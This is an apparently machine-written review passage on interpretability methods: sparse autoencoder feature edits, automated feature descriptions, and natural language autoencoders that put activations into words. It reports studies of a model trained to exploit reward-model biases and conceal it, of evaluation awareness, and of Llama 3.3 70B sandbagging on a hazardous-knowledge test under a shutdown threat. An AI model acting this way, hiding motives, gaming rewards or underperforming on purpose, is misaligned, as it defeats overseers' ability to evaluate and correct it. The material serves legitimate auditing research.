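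For example, suppose the gradient is (0.1, −0.3). A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) is active at strength 2. Removing it changes the activation by (−1.2, −1.6), so the estimated effect is −0.12 + 0.48 = 0.36. Another feature has direction (0.96, 0.28) and strength 8. Removing it changes the activation four times as much, but the estimated effect is only about −0.10 because its direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. In the Turkish example, too, the estimates from the gradient were close to both results.

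Guo and colleagues tested the estimate on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to the component of the activation along each feature's direction and used its slope to predict what an edit would do. Among removals of single features that had some effect, the predictions had the right sign this often:

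| Model | Gradient estimate | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results appear worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features chosen by the importance measure had a noticeable effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the probe, nearly always for this reason. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of these failures but still overstated the effects overall.

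The probe also misjudged the size of effects. For steering, the gradient's estimate was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two splits exactly into three parts:

- The output's slope across prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity to a small change on any one prompt.
- A feature's activity can go along with other changes in the activation that the edit leaves alone. In the example with x₁ and x₂, this is the whole error when the model uses only x₂.
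- The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity can vary together. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on half the prompts, where the output ignores it, and strength 0 on the rest, where the output's sensitivity to it is 1. Multiplying the averages, 2 and 0.5, predicts that removing the feature lowers the output by 1, but removal has no effect on any prompt.

Ranking features by the gradient estimate also helped choose which ones to edit. This ranking put the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the importance measure did so in three and the probe in one. When the researchers removed sets of features on new prompts, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in every comparison. Their average effect was larger than that of the sets chosen by the importance measure in only three of the four models.

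The estimate is reliable only for small edits. It matched the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, and it usually had the right sign when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half in most cases. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest value, so they could have learned the effect only by running the steered model.

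### Changing a feature without changing the rest

Running the edited model raises a problem of its own, because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If researchers change the strengths from z to z′ and give the model b + Dz′, they also discard the reconstruction error e, and the output may change for that reason alone. Adding the error back leaves only the intended change:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

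In the small dictionary example from the start, the activation was (1.4, 0.4), and the SAE rebuilt it as (1.3, 0.4) with feature strengths of 1, 0 and 0.5. Removing the third feature, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), should subtract (0.3, 0.4) from the activation and leave (1.1, 0). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction instead gives (1, 0), which subtracts an extra 0.1 from the first coordinate that is unrelated to the feature.

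Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend further checks, each testing a different explanation for a change in the output. A null edit leaves every feature's strength unchanged. It should have no effect under the formula above, but if the error term is left out, it measures the damage from reconstruction. A control of matched size changes the activation by the same amount as the original edit but in another direction, to test whether any change that large would have the same effect.

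Replacement values that occur naturally, such as the feature's strength on another real prompt, reduce the risk of pushing the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Keeping the error does not remove that risk. Researchers can use off-target measurements to check whether an edit changes outputs it should leave alone. For example, if an edit is meant to change which language the model names for Turkey, the researcher should check whether it also changes the capital.

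The Turkish example includes an informal version of the size control. Removing the top-ranked feature disturbed the activation much more but hardly affected the answer, so the rise to 0.403 was probably not a response to disturbance in general.

### A successful edit through an unused route

An edit can have the predicted effect and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Makelov and co-authors demonstrated this in 2024, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. They copied the component along one direction from one input's activation to another's, and the model's answer changed as if the direction carried the relevant information. But the direction combined a part that varied with the concept but was disconnected from the output with a normally dormant part that could affect the output.

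Call these two parts u and w, each of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the two inputs differ by d along u and not at all along w. The mixed direction is v = (u + w) / √2, and copying the component along it changes the activation by

(du · v)v = (d/2)(u + w)

The edit therefore adds half of the difference along w, where the inputs did not differ. If the output changes by g for each unit along w, the edit changes it by gd/2. Copying either component alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on the component along u and the inputs have the same component along w.

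The earlier film-review example, in which the model's verdict is the sum of the second and third numbers in the activation, had this structure, with d = 2 and g = 1. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from the approving review's activation changes it from (2, 0, 1) to (1, −1, 1) and lowers the verdict from 1 to 0. This result would mislead as much as copying the direction into the neutral review did. The two results would seem to confirm each other, although neither intervention changes the third number, which normally determines the difference between the reviews.

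The gradient estimate would predict both changes exactly, because both are real effects of the edits. Guo and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the effect of a specified edit and treat which mechanism produces a behaviour as a broader question. In the film example, the problem is noticeable because the second number becomes 1 or −1, when it is 0 for both real reviews. Such a departure is much harder to spot among thousands of numbers, especially when nobody knows in advance which parts of a direction are normally inactive.

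Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose two features have strengths a and b, and the model computes

verdict = min(1, a + b)

When both strengths are 1, the verdict is 1. Removing either feature leaves it at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. A gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing both would also be zero, because slightly decreasing either strength does not change the verdict.

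Removing features in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that claims about whether a feature is necessary or sufficient apply only to the interventions and contexts that researchers tested.

### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

Most automatic descriptions of a feature are based on passages that activate it. They can describe those passages accurately without indicating how the feature affects the output. Huang and colleagues had already found little causal effect in neurons whose descriptions scored well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes features by both the text that activates them and their effect on the output. In one example, a feature is active on sentences about competition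 in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They compared three sources of evidence for the explainer, GPT-4o mini:

- MaxAct, the usual method, supplies passages that strongly activate the feature.
- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights and supplies the 50 tokens it favours most and the 50 it favours least. This needs no example passages.
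- TokenChange runs the model on 32 short passages with and without the feature amplified, and supplies the tokens whose scores change most.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge read the description and chose which of the three sets of text it matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

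MaxAct generally did better on the input test, and VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. On neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for instance, 85.6% of MaxAct's descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the methods improved results on both tests. For SAE features of Gemma 2, the combinations scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method.

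Even so, on the output test, the best descriptions led the judge to the right text only about 66% of the time for features from the model's main stream of activations, and 45% to 50% for those from its feed-forward layers, even though the alternatives came from random features. The input test is also lenient, since "animals" would pass as a description of a neuron that responds only to pets. TokenChange's advantage on the output test is partly to be expected, because the method and the test both amplify the feature.

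A comparison by hand is easier to interpret. The researchers took 100 SAE features whose MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions had both passed both tests, and compared the two descriptions of each:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

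For more than half of these features, then, relying on only one kind of description would have left something out.

Output descriptions can also help activate features that seem never to fire. Using prompts based on such descriptions and their tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the seemingly dead features they tried in Gemma 2's main stream of activations and 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the special token that begins a text. This shows that the features can fire, but shows little about what they contribute in ordinary passages.

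### Four measures instead of one score

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, divide the match between a feature and its description into four measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do |
| Responsiveness | Whether the feature is more active on natural passages that contain the concept than on those that don't |
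| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations fall only on the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the concept |

Clarity and Responsiveness use the same formula. If A is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept activates the feature more than the text without it, the score is

|2A − 1|

A score of 0 means that the feature does not distinguish the two groups of texts. The score is an absolute value because a neuron can represent something through low values, so a feature that is reliably *less* active on the concept also scores 1.

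Purity uses average precision, which ranks the passages from strongest to weakest activation. At each passage that contains the concept, it calculates the share of passages so far that contain it, then averages these shares. Suppose a sample has 10 passages with the concept and 1,000 without it. If 10 passages without the concept activate the feature most strongly, followed by all 10 with it, Responsiveness is 0.98 but Purity is only 0.33. Someone who read the feature's ten strongest examples would not find the concept in any of them, despite the high Responsiveness score.

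For Faithfulness, the researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors and have a language model judge how many of the resulting texts contain the concept. If R is the largest share and R₀ the share with the feature set to zero, the score is

max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 10% of texts without the feature and in 40% at the most effective strength, the score is 0.33. The score measures less than its name suggests, because a direction like the one Makelov and co-authors studied could score highly even though the model does not normally use it.

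Puri and colleagues applied the measures to published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Many had high simulation scores but low Purity. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on Clarity and Responsiveness, and worse on Purity. The researchers attribute this to the explainer's training, which rewarded descriptions that scored well in simulation. Their own descriptions had slightly lower Clarity than the published ones but much better Responsiveness and Purity.

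### Do well-described features steer better?

The largest comparison of tracking and steering is a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built from Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For 500 concepts at each of two layers per model, they tested how well different methods could detect the concept in a text and make the model write about it. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

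3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a 0 for any of them gives 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing. Detection scores are AUC values, for which 0.5 is chance. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
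| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. Choosing an SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. A method based on word counts, which needs no access to the model, also detected concepts better than SAE features chosen by their original labels, though Wu and colleagues point out that texts written by a language model contain statistical patterns that help such a method.

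They also attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor results to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak link between how well an SAE's descriptions predicted activity and how well it steered. Ranking the SAEs on each measure gave a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, where unrelated rankings would agree on half. If bad descriptions were the main problem, the link should be stronger.

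The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over an earlier selection method, but steering performance was no longer linked to interpretability. The researchers compared average scores for whole SAEs, so the study does not directly show whether a well-described feature steers better than a poorly described one from the same SAE.

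In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept common tags, favoured features with a strong effect on the output and took the 50 best matches for each site. Their steering edit kept the reconstruction error, and they chose the edit's strength separately for each feature.

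In AxBench, SAE features had scored 0.191 and 0.140 on the two layers of this model, LoRA 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting 1.075 and 1.072. With the new labels, SAE features scored about 0.6 on several sites, roughly the same as LoRA, but prompting still scored higher. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler. SAE features nearly matched prompting on the rating for the concept alone, so the new labels seem to describe what the features promote.

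The rebuttal doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA under equal conditions. Its LoRA figures come from AxBench's original concepts, and simpler concepts might have raised them too. The SAE also had an easier task, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that its features matched best, while AxBench sampled concepts from a published list. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept can't choose it by how well a feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

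In the rebuttal, leaving out the check on a feature's effect on the output made little difference, so features that matched a tag usually promoted it as well. This complicates the case against choosing features by what they track. The result may be partly due to the kind of effect being tested. A feature active on posts about baseball may well make a model write about baseball, but in the tests by Guo and colleagues, a feature had to change the probability of one particular answer.

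## Language models trained to put activations into words

Most of the descriptions discussed so far came from passages that activate a feature. Researchers can also train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to take an activation as input and describe what it contains. A simulator predicts activations from a description, whereas a verbalizer starts from a real activation. But an activation also contains a lot of information about the text the model was reading. A verbalizer that infers the text can produce a convincing account of what a model would probably compute while reading it, whether or not the model under study did so.

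### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. The NLA's verbalizer turns an activation into text, and its reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

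The researchers take an activation h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length 1. They insert it into the verbalizer's prompt where the embedding of a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this explanation. It has the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step that produces the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training tries to make the squared error small on average:

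‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, comparing ĥ with h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. Each explanation it writes receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each snippet of text, Opus described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the snippet ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. At this stage, NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

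The verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses, based on a text, about what a reader of it would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What a good reconstruction shows

If a verbalizer wrote "London" whenever a text was about Paris and "Paris" whenever it was about London, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate, but every statement about the two cities would be false. The preparation makes such a swap unlikely because both networks start with the ordinary meanings of words, but the squared error does not penalize it.

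Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An earlier result, recounted in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also suggests this. A researcher named Chalnev built a similar system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better.

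Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations relied on a private code between the two networks. When they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words must carry most of the information. But this test would not detect false statements, because a false statement keeps its ordinary meaning when translated.

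The squared error can also fail to reward true statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose an explanation correctly rules out the last two. The remaining two average to zero, so any prediction of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. Their alternative training method, which rewards explanations for narrowing down the possibilities, kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

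For these reasons, a reconstruction score for a whole explanation can't show whether a particular sentence in it is true, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses faithfulness one claim at a time.

### Invented details

Claims about the input are the easiest to check because researchers have the text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model was completing a couplet about a man and a carrot, and the NLA's explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another explanation, of an activation from a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

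Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are usually related to the passage's subject. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean source, for example, may still help the reconstructor by indicating that the passage is about Korean history. These differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

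The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs trained, but Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in explanations from four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models either contradicted the source text or had no support in it.

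The share of claims unsupported by the text is different from the share that are false about the model. If an explanation correctly reports that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", this method would count the claim as unsupported because nothing in the text so far supports it. Some claims are more clearly wrong. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered several names, all incorrect.

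Anthropic's researchers read explanations for recurring themes and look for independent evidence. Repetition is useful but limited evidence, because a verbalizer may make the same mistaken inference from similar activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially improved accuracy by rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones during a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

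### An audit for a hidden motive

The errors would matter less if explanations still led investigators to the right conclusion. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. A language model acting as an auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

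According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when the auditor could not search the model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. When it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When it could search the data from every stage, it looked mainly in the later ones, and the NLA raised its success rate.

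The source of the NLA's useful statements is harder to determine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text without the fictional documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the Oxford study. The verbalizer could therefore have mentioned reward-model bias even if the activation contained no trace of it.

Two details suggest that the activations mattered. The relevant statements appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the broader idea of reward-model bias. A verbalizer that relied only on memory should not have been so sensitive to position and layer. Whether a statement came from the activations or from memory affects how well it supports the claim that the model was thinking about reward models at that moment. It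 may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, because the original model has probably learned whatever the copy learned.

### Getting the answers without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which predates NLAs, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues investigated where verbalizers' answers come from. They call information privileged if someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a model's processing of a prompt without training the model for the task, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions from the activations at every token.

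The questions covered six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same language model received the input text and the question, with no activations. The average accuracies were:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. This approach got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% of the sports, compared with 84% for LIT. A verbalizer could therefore do well on such questions without reporting anything the model had added to the text, although this doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text.

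A better test needs facts that the model under study has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of imaginary people and asked verbalizers for each person's country, favourite food and four other details. In one version, the details fitted stereotypes suggested by the person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. In a third, they invented both the names and the details.

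LIT's accuracy on Llama averaged 33% with the stereotyped details, 3.5% with the shuffled ones and 0% with the invented ones. The invented details were a harsh test because the verbalizer had to write words it had never seen. The shuffled details used ordinary words, but the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the model had learned, apparently because the verbalizer was inferring them from the names.

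They also taught the invented facts to the verbalizer. LIT then averaged 24% when the model under study had learned the facts too, and 27% when it had not. A verbalizer that only reported the model's knowledge should have scored zero in the second case. Both scores are modest, since each detail had at most ten possible answers, and they give no sign that the model's own knowledge contributed anything.

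Li and colleagues recommend tests built on knowledge that only the model under study has, either because researchers trained it on that knowledge or because its training data is more recent. Researchers could also choose inputs that the verbalizer and the model under study answer differently, and see whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the other model's activations. Li and colleagues' experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering, so they don't establish how well NLAs would work for much larger models.

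Text-only baselines for NLAs give mixed results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model given the whole input would probably score well on all the tests of information recovery they use to compare NLAs with one another. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text with almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did far better than Qwen had. The explanations therefore seem to reveal something that Qwen represents but can't readily report, though an auditor with a stronger model might learn it from the text alone.

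Longer training does not reliably help. Scores for identifying a book's period and for detecting unwritten steps in mathematics problems rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation.

Text alone was also enough in a test of what causes a model's behaviour, reported in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model read the original transcript and predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to an NLA, SAE features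 or activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA explicitly connected the two only 0.6% of the time. It could accurately describe what an activation contains without explaining why the model acted as it did.

### When a model explains itself

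*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* appears to contradict Li and colleagues. It reports that models have privileged access to their own internals and, after training, can explain them better than other models can. The training used results from actual experiments on a model, and covered three kinds of explanation:

- Feature descriptions state what kind of input activates a given direction.
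- Patching predictions state how the output would change if researchers replaced part of an activation. For example, they might copy an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
- Ablation predictions state how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone deleted a hint such as "Hint: A".

The explainers were fine-tuned copies of the model under study or of other models. The target was Llama 3.1 8B in the first two rows below and Qwen3-8B in the last two, and each served as the "other model" for the other:

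| Task and measure | Trained copy of the same model | Trained copy of the other model | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, agreement with existing labels | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Whole activations, simulation score × 100 | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| Patching, exact answers | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Hint removal, exact answers | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The advantage is large on every task except feature labels. Part of it may come from compatibility between the models' activations. Qwen could use Llama's activations only after a learned conversion, and its score fell sharply on whole activations, which it had not been trained on. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 12.6 on whole activations, but 33.8 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target.

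The hint test may not require reading activations. The explainer is given the question, so a copy of Qwen could work out its own answer with and without the hint, and its answers would tend to match the original's. This is useful for predicting behaviour, and it would also reconcile the two studies. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers draw on their own knowledge, which usually matches the studied model's knowledge when the verbalizer is a copy of that model.

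The correct answers in the patching and hint tasks are outcomes that researchers measured by running the model, so an explanation can't score well just by sounding plausible.

### Describing a feature from its direction

A verbalizer can take an SAE feature's direction as input in place of an activation. In the simplest version, researchers insert the direction as if it were a word into a model with no extra training for the task, then ask the model to define it. The top right score in the table, 40.1, comes from SelfIE, a method of this kind. SelfIE's results depend heavily on how strongly researchers scale the direction, and this score already reflects the best of five strengths. Copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5.

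*SAEVerbalizer* instead trains the model to describe directions. It adds the direction v to the activations h of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α · n · v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the prompt's activations and α controls the strength. Training then adjusts the layers after this point so that the model writes the feature's existing label. On a difficult set of unseen features from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, 56% of the new descriptions agreed with the existing labels. Agreement fell to about 25% at layer 53 and was below 7% in a late layer of the smallest model tested.

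With this design, the verbalizer cannot infer the answer from the prompt, which is the same for every feature and contains no passage. In further experiments, adding two directions produced a description that combined their meanings, and reversing a direction changed the description accordingly, so the descriptions do depend on the direction. But the training labels came from Neuronpedia's collection of activating passages, so the verbalizer has learned to predict what someone would write after reading such passages. If those labels omit a feature's effect on the output, training does not teach the verbalizer to mention it.

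### Separating reading from guessing

Swapping explanations is a simple way to check whether they depend on their activations. Lek and colleagues had a language model answer questions using an NLA's explanation of one text, then using its explanation of a similar text with a different answer. The two texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training steps, the correct answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the right explanation as with the wrong one. The explanations therefore contained details specific to each activation, although these could all have been details of the text.

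A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A verbalizer trained only on the original, unaltered model received activations from three of these models as they processed the same prompt, and it gave three different answers. Neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference, which is strong evidence that the verbalizer was using information from the activations.

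In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered models and gave the verbalizer the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models. In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the words into the models, which may make them easier to detect than the subtler causes of ordinary behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues investigated.

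Interventions can test claims about what a model believes or plans. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness (the model suspecting a test) on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations. A verbalizer could produce that gap by recognizing the benchmark's format. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness, but a verbalizer that relied only on the text would respond to that too. Changing the model's activations is a more informative test. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, and subtracting that direction lowered it.

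Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to change the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's explanation included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the explanation with mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the edit worked only about half the time.

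That edit might simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without naming a number for the model to produce. Odd answers were more common after the resulting edit than after a random one. The original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not easily reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

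## Feature dashboards, automatic labels and keyword stand-ins

Anyone with a web browser can look up an SAE feature without running a model. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and similar directions. Each has its own page, called a dashboard, which shows measured activations beside a label written by a language model. People who want a feature for steering or monitoring often start from the label, because it is the only part of the page they can search by topic.

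### What a dashboard shows

Feature 20156 belongs to a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia gives it two labels. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard". Only the second label implies that the feature fires on mentions of a car's dashboard. The feature's Neuronpedia page lists it as active on 0.003% of tokens. If that figure comes from the 24,576 passages of 128 tokens listed on the page, the feature fired about 94 times.

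The parts of a dashboard differ in where they come from:

| Part of the page | Origin |
|---|---|
| Example passages, share of tokens on which the feature is active | Measured by running the model and the SAE on stored text |
| Tokens the feature favours or disfavours | Calculated from the feature's direction and the model's output weights |
| Label | Inferred by a language model |
| Score of the label | A language model's predictions, compared with measured activations |
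| Test on the reader's own text | Measured on request |

One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the most strongly activating token and the ten tokens the feature favours most. It includes no examples of text where the feature is inactive. Neuronpedia warns that automatic labels are often wrong. Label scores can also mislead, since Chen matched or beat many of them without reading the labels.

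Dashboards usually show little about weak activations, near misses and the feature's effect on the output. The list of favoured tokens is only a rough guide to that effect. For feature 20156, the list is mostly variants of "dashboard", but the calculation skips the 32 layers between the feature and the output. Readers can fill some of these gaps by running their own text through a feature, and Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains how. Testing a sentence about a dusty car dashboard, for example, would help to decide between the two labels.

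### Steering by label

Hussein and colleagues teach newcomers a simple procedure in which they label the features, then strengthen the one whose label matches the desired concept. If that label is wrong, the intervention strengthens something other than the desired concept.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this procedure to sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent. Its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. The researchers then used automatic labels to pick 15 features from an SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 50. Five labels suggested deception or testing, five suggested expertise or truthfulness, and five seemed unrelated. They steered with each feature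 at four strengths and calculated how much of the lost accuracy returned:

recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

A post on the same experiment, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, gives the highest recovery rates, from which the accuracies in the last column follow:

| Intervention | Why the researchers chose it | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "Random selection probability word problems" | Unrelated control | 26.3% | 26.9% |
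| Suppressing "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" | Related to sandbagging | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Amplifying "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" | Unrelated control | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Telling the model that it is deployed and not in an evaluation | Simple comparison | 83.3% | 51.4% |

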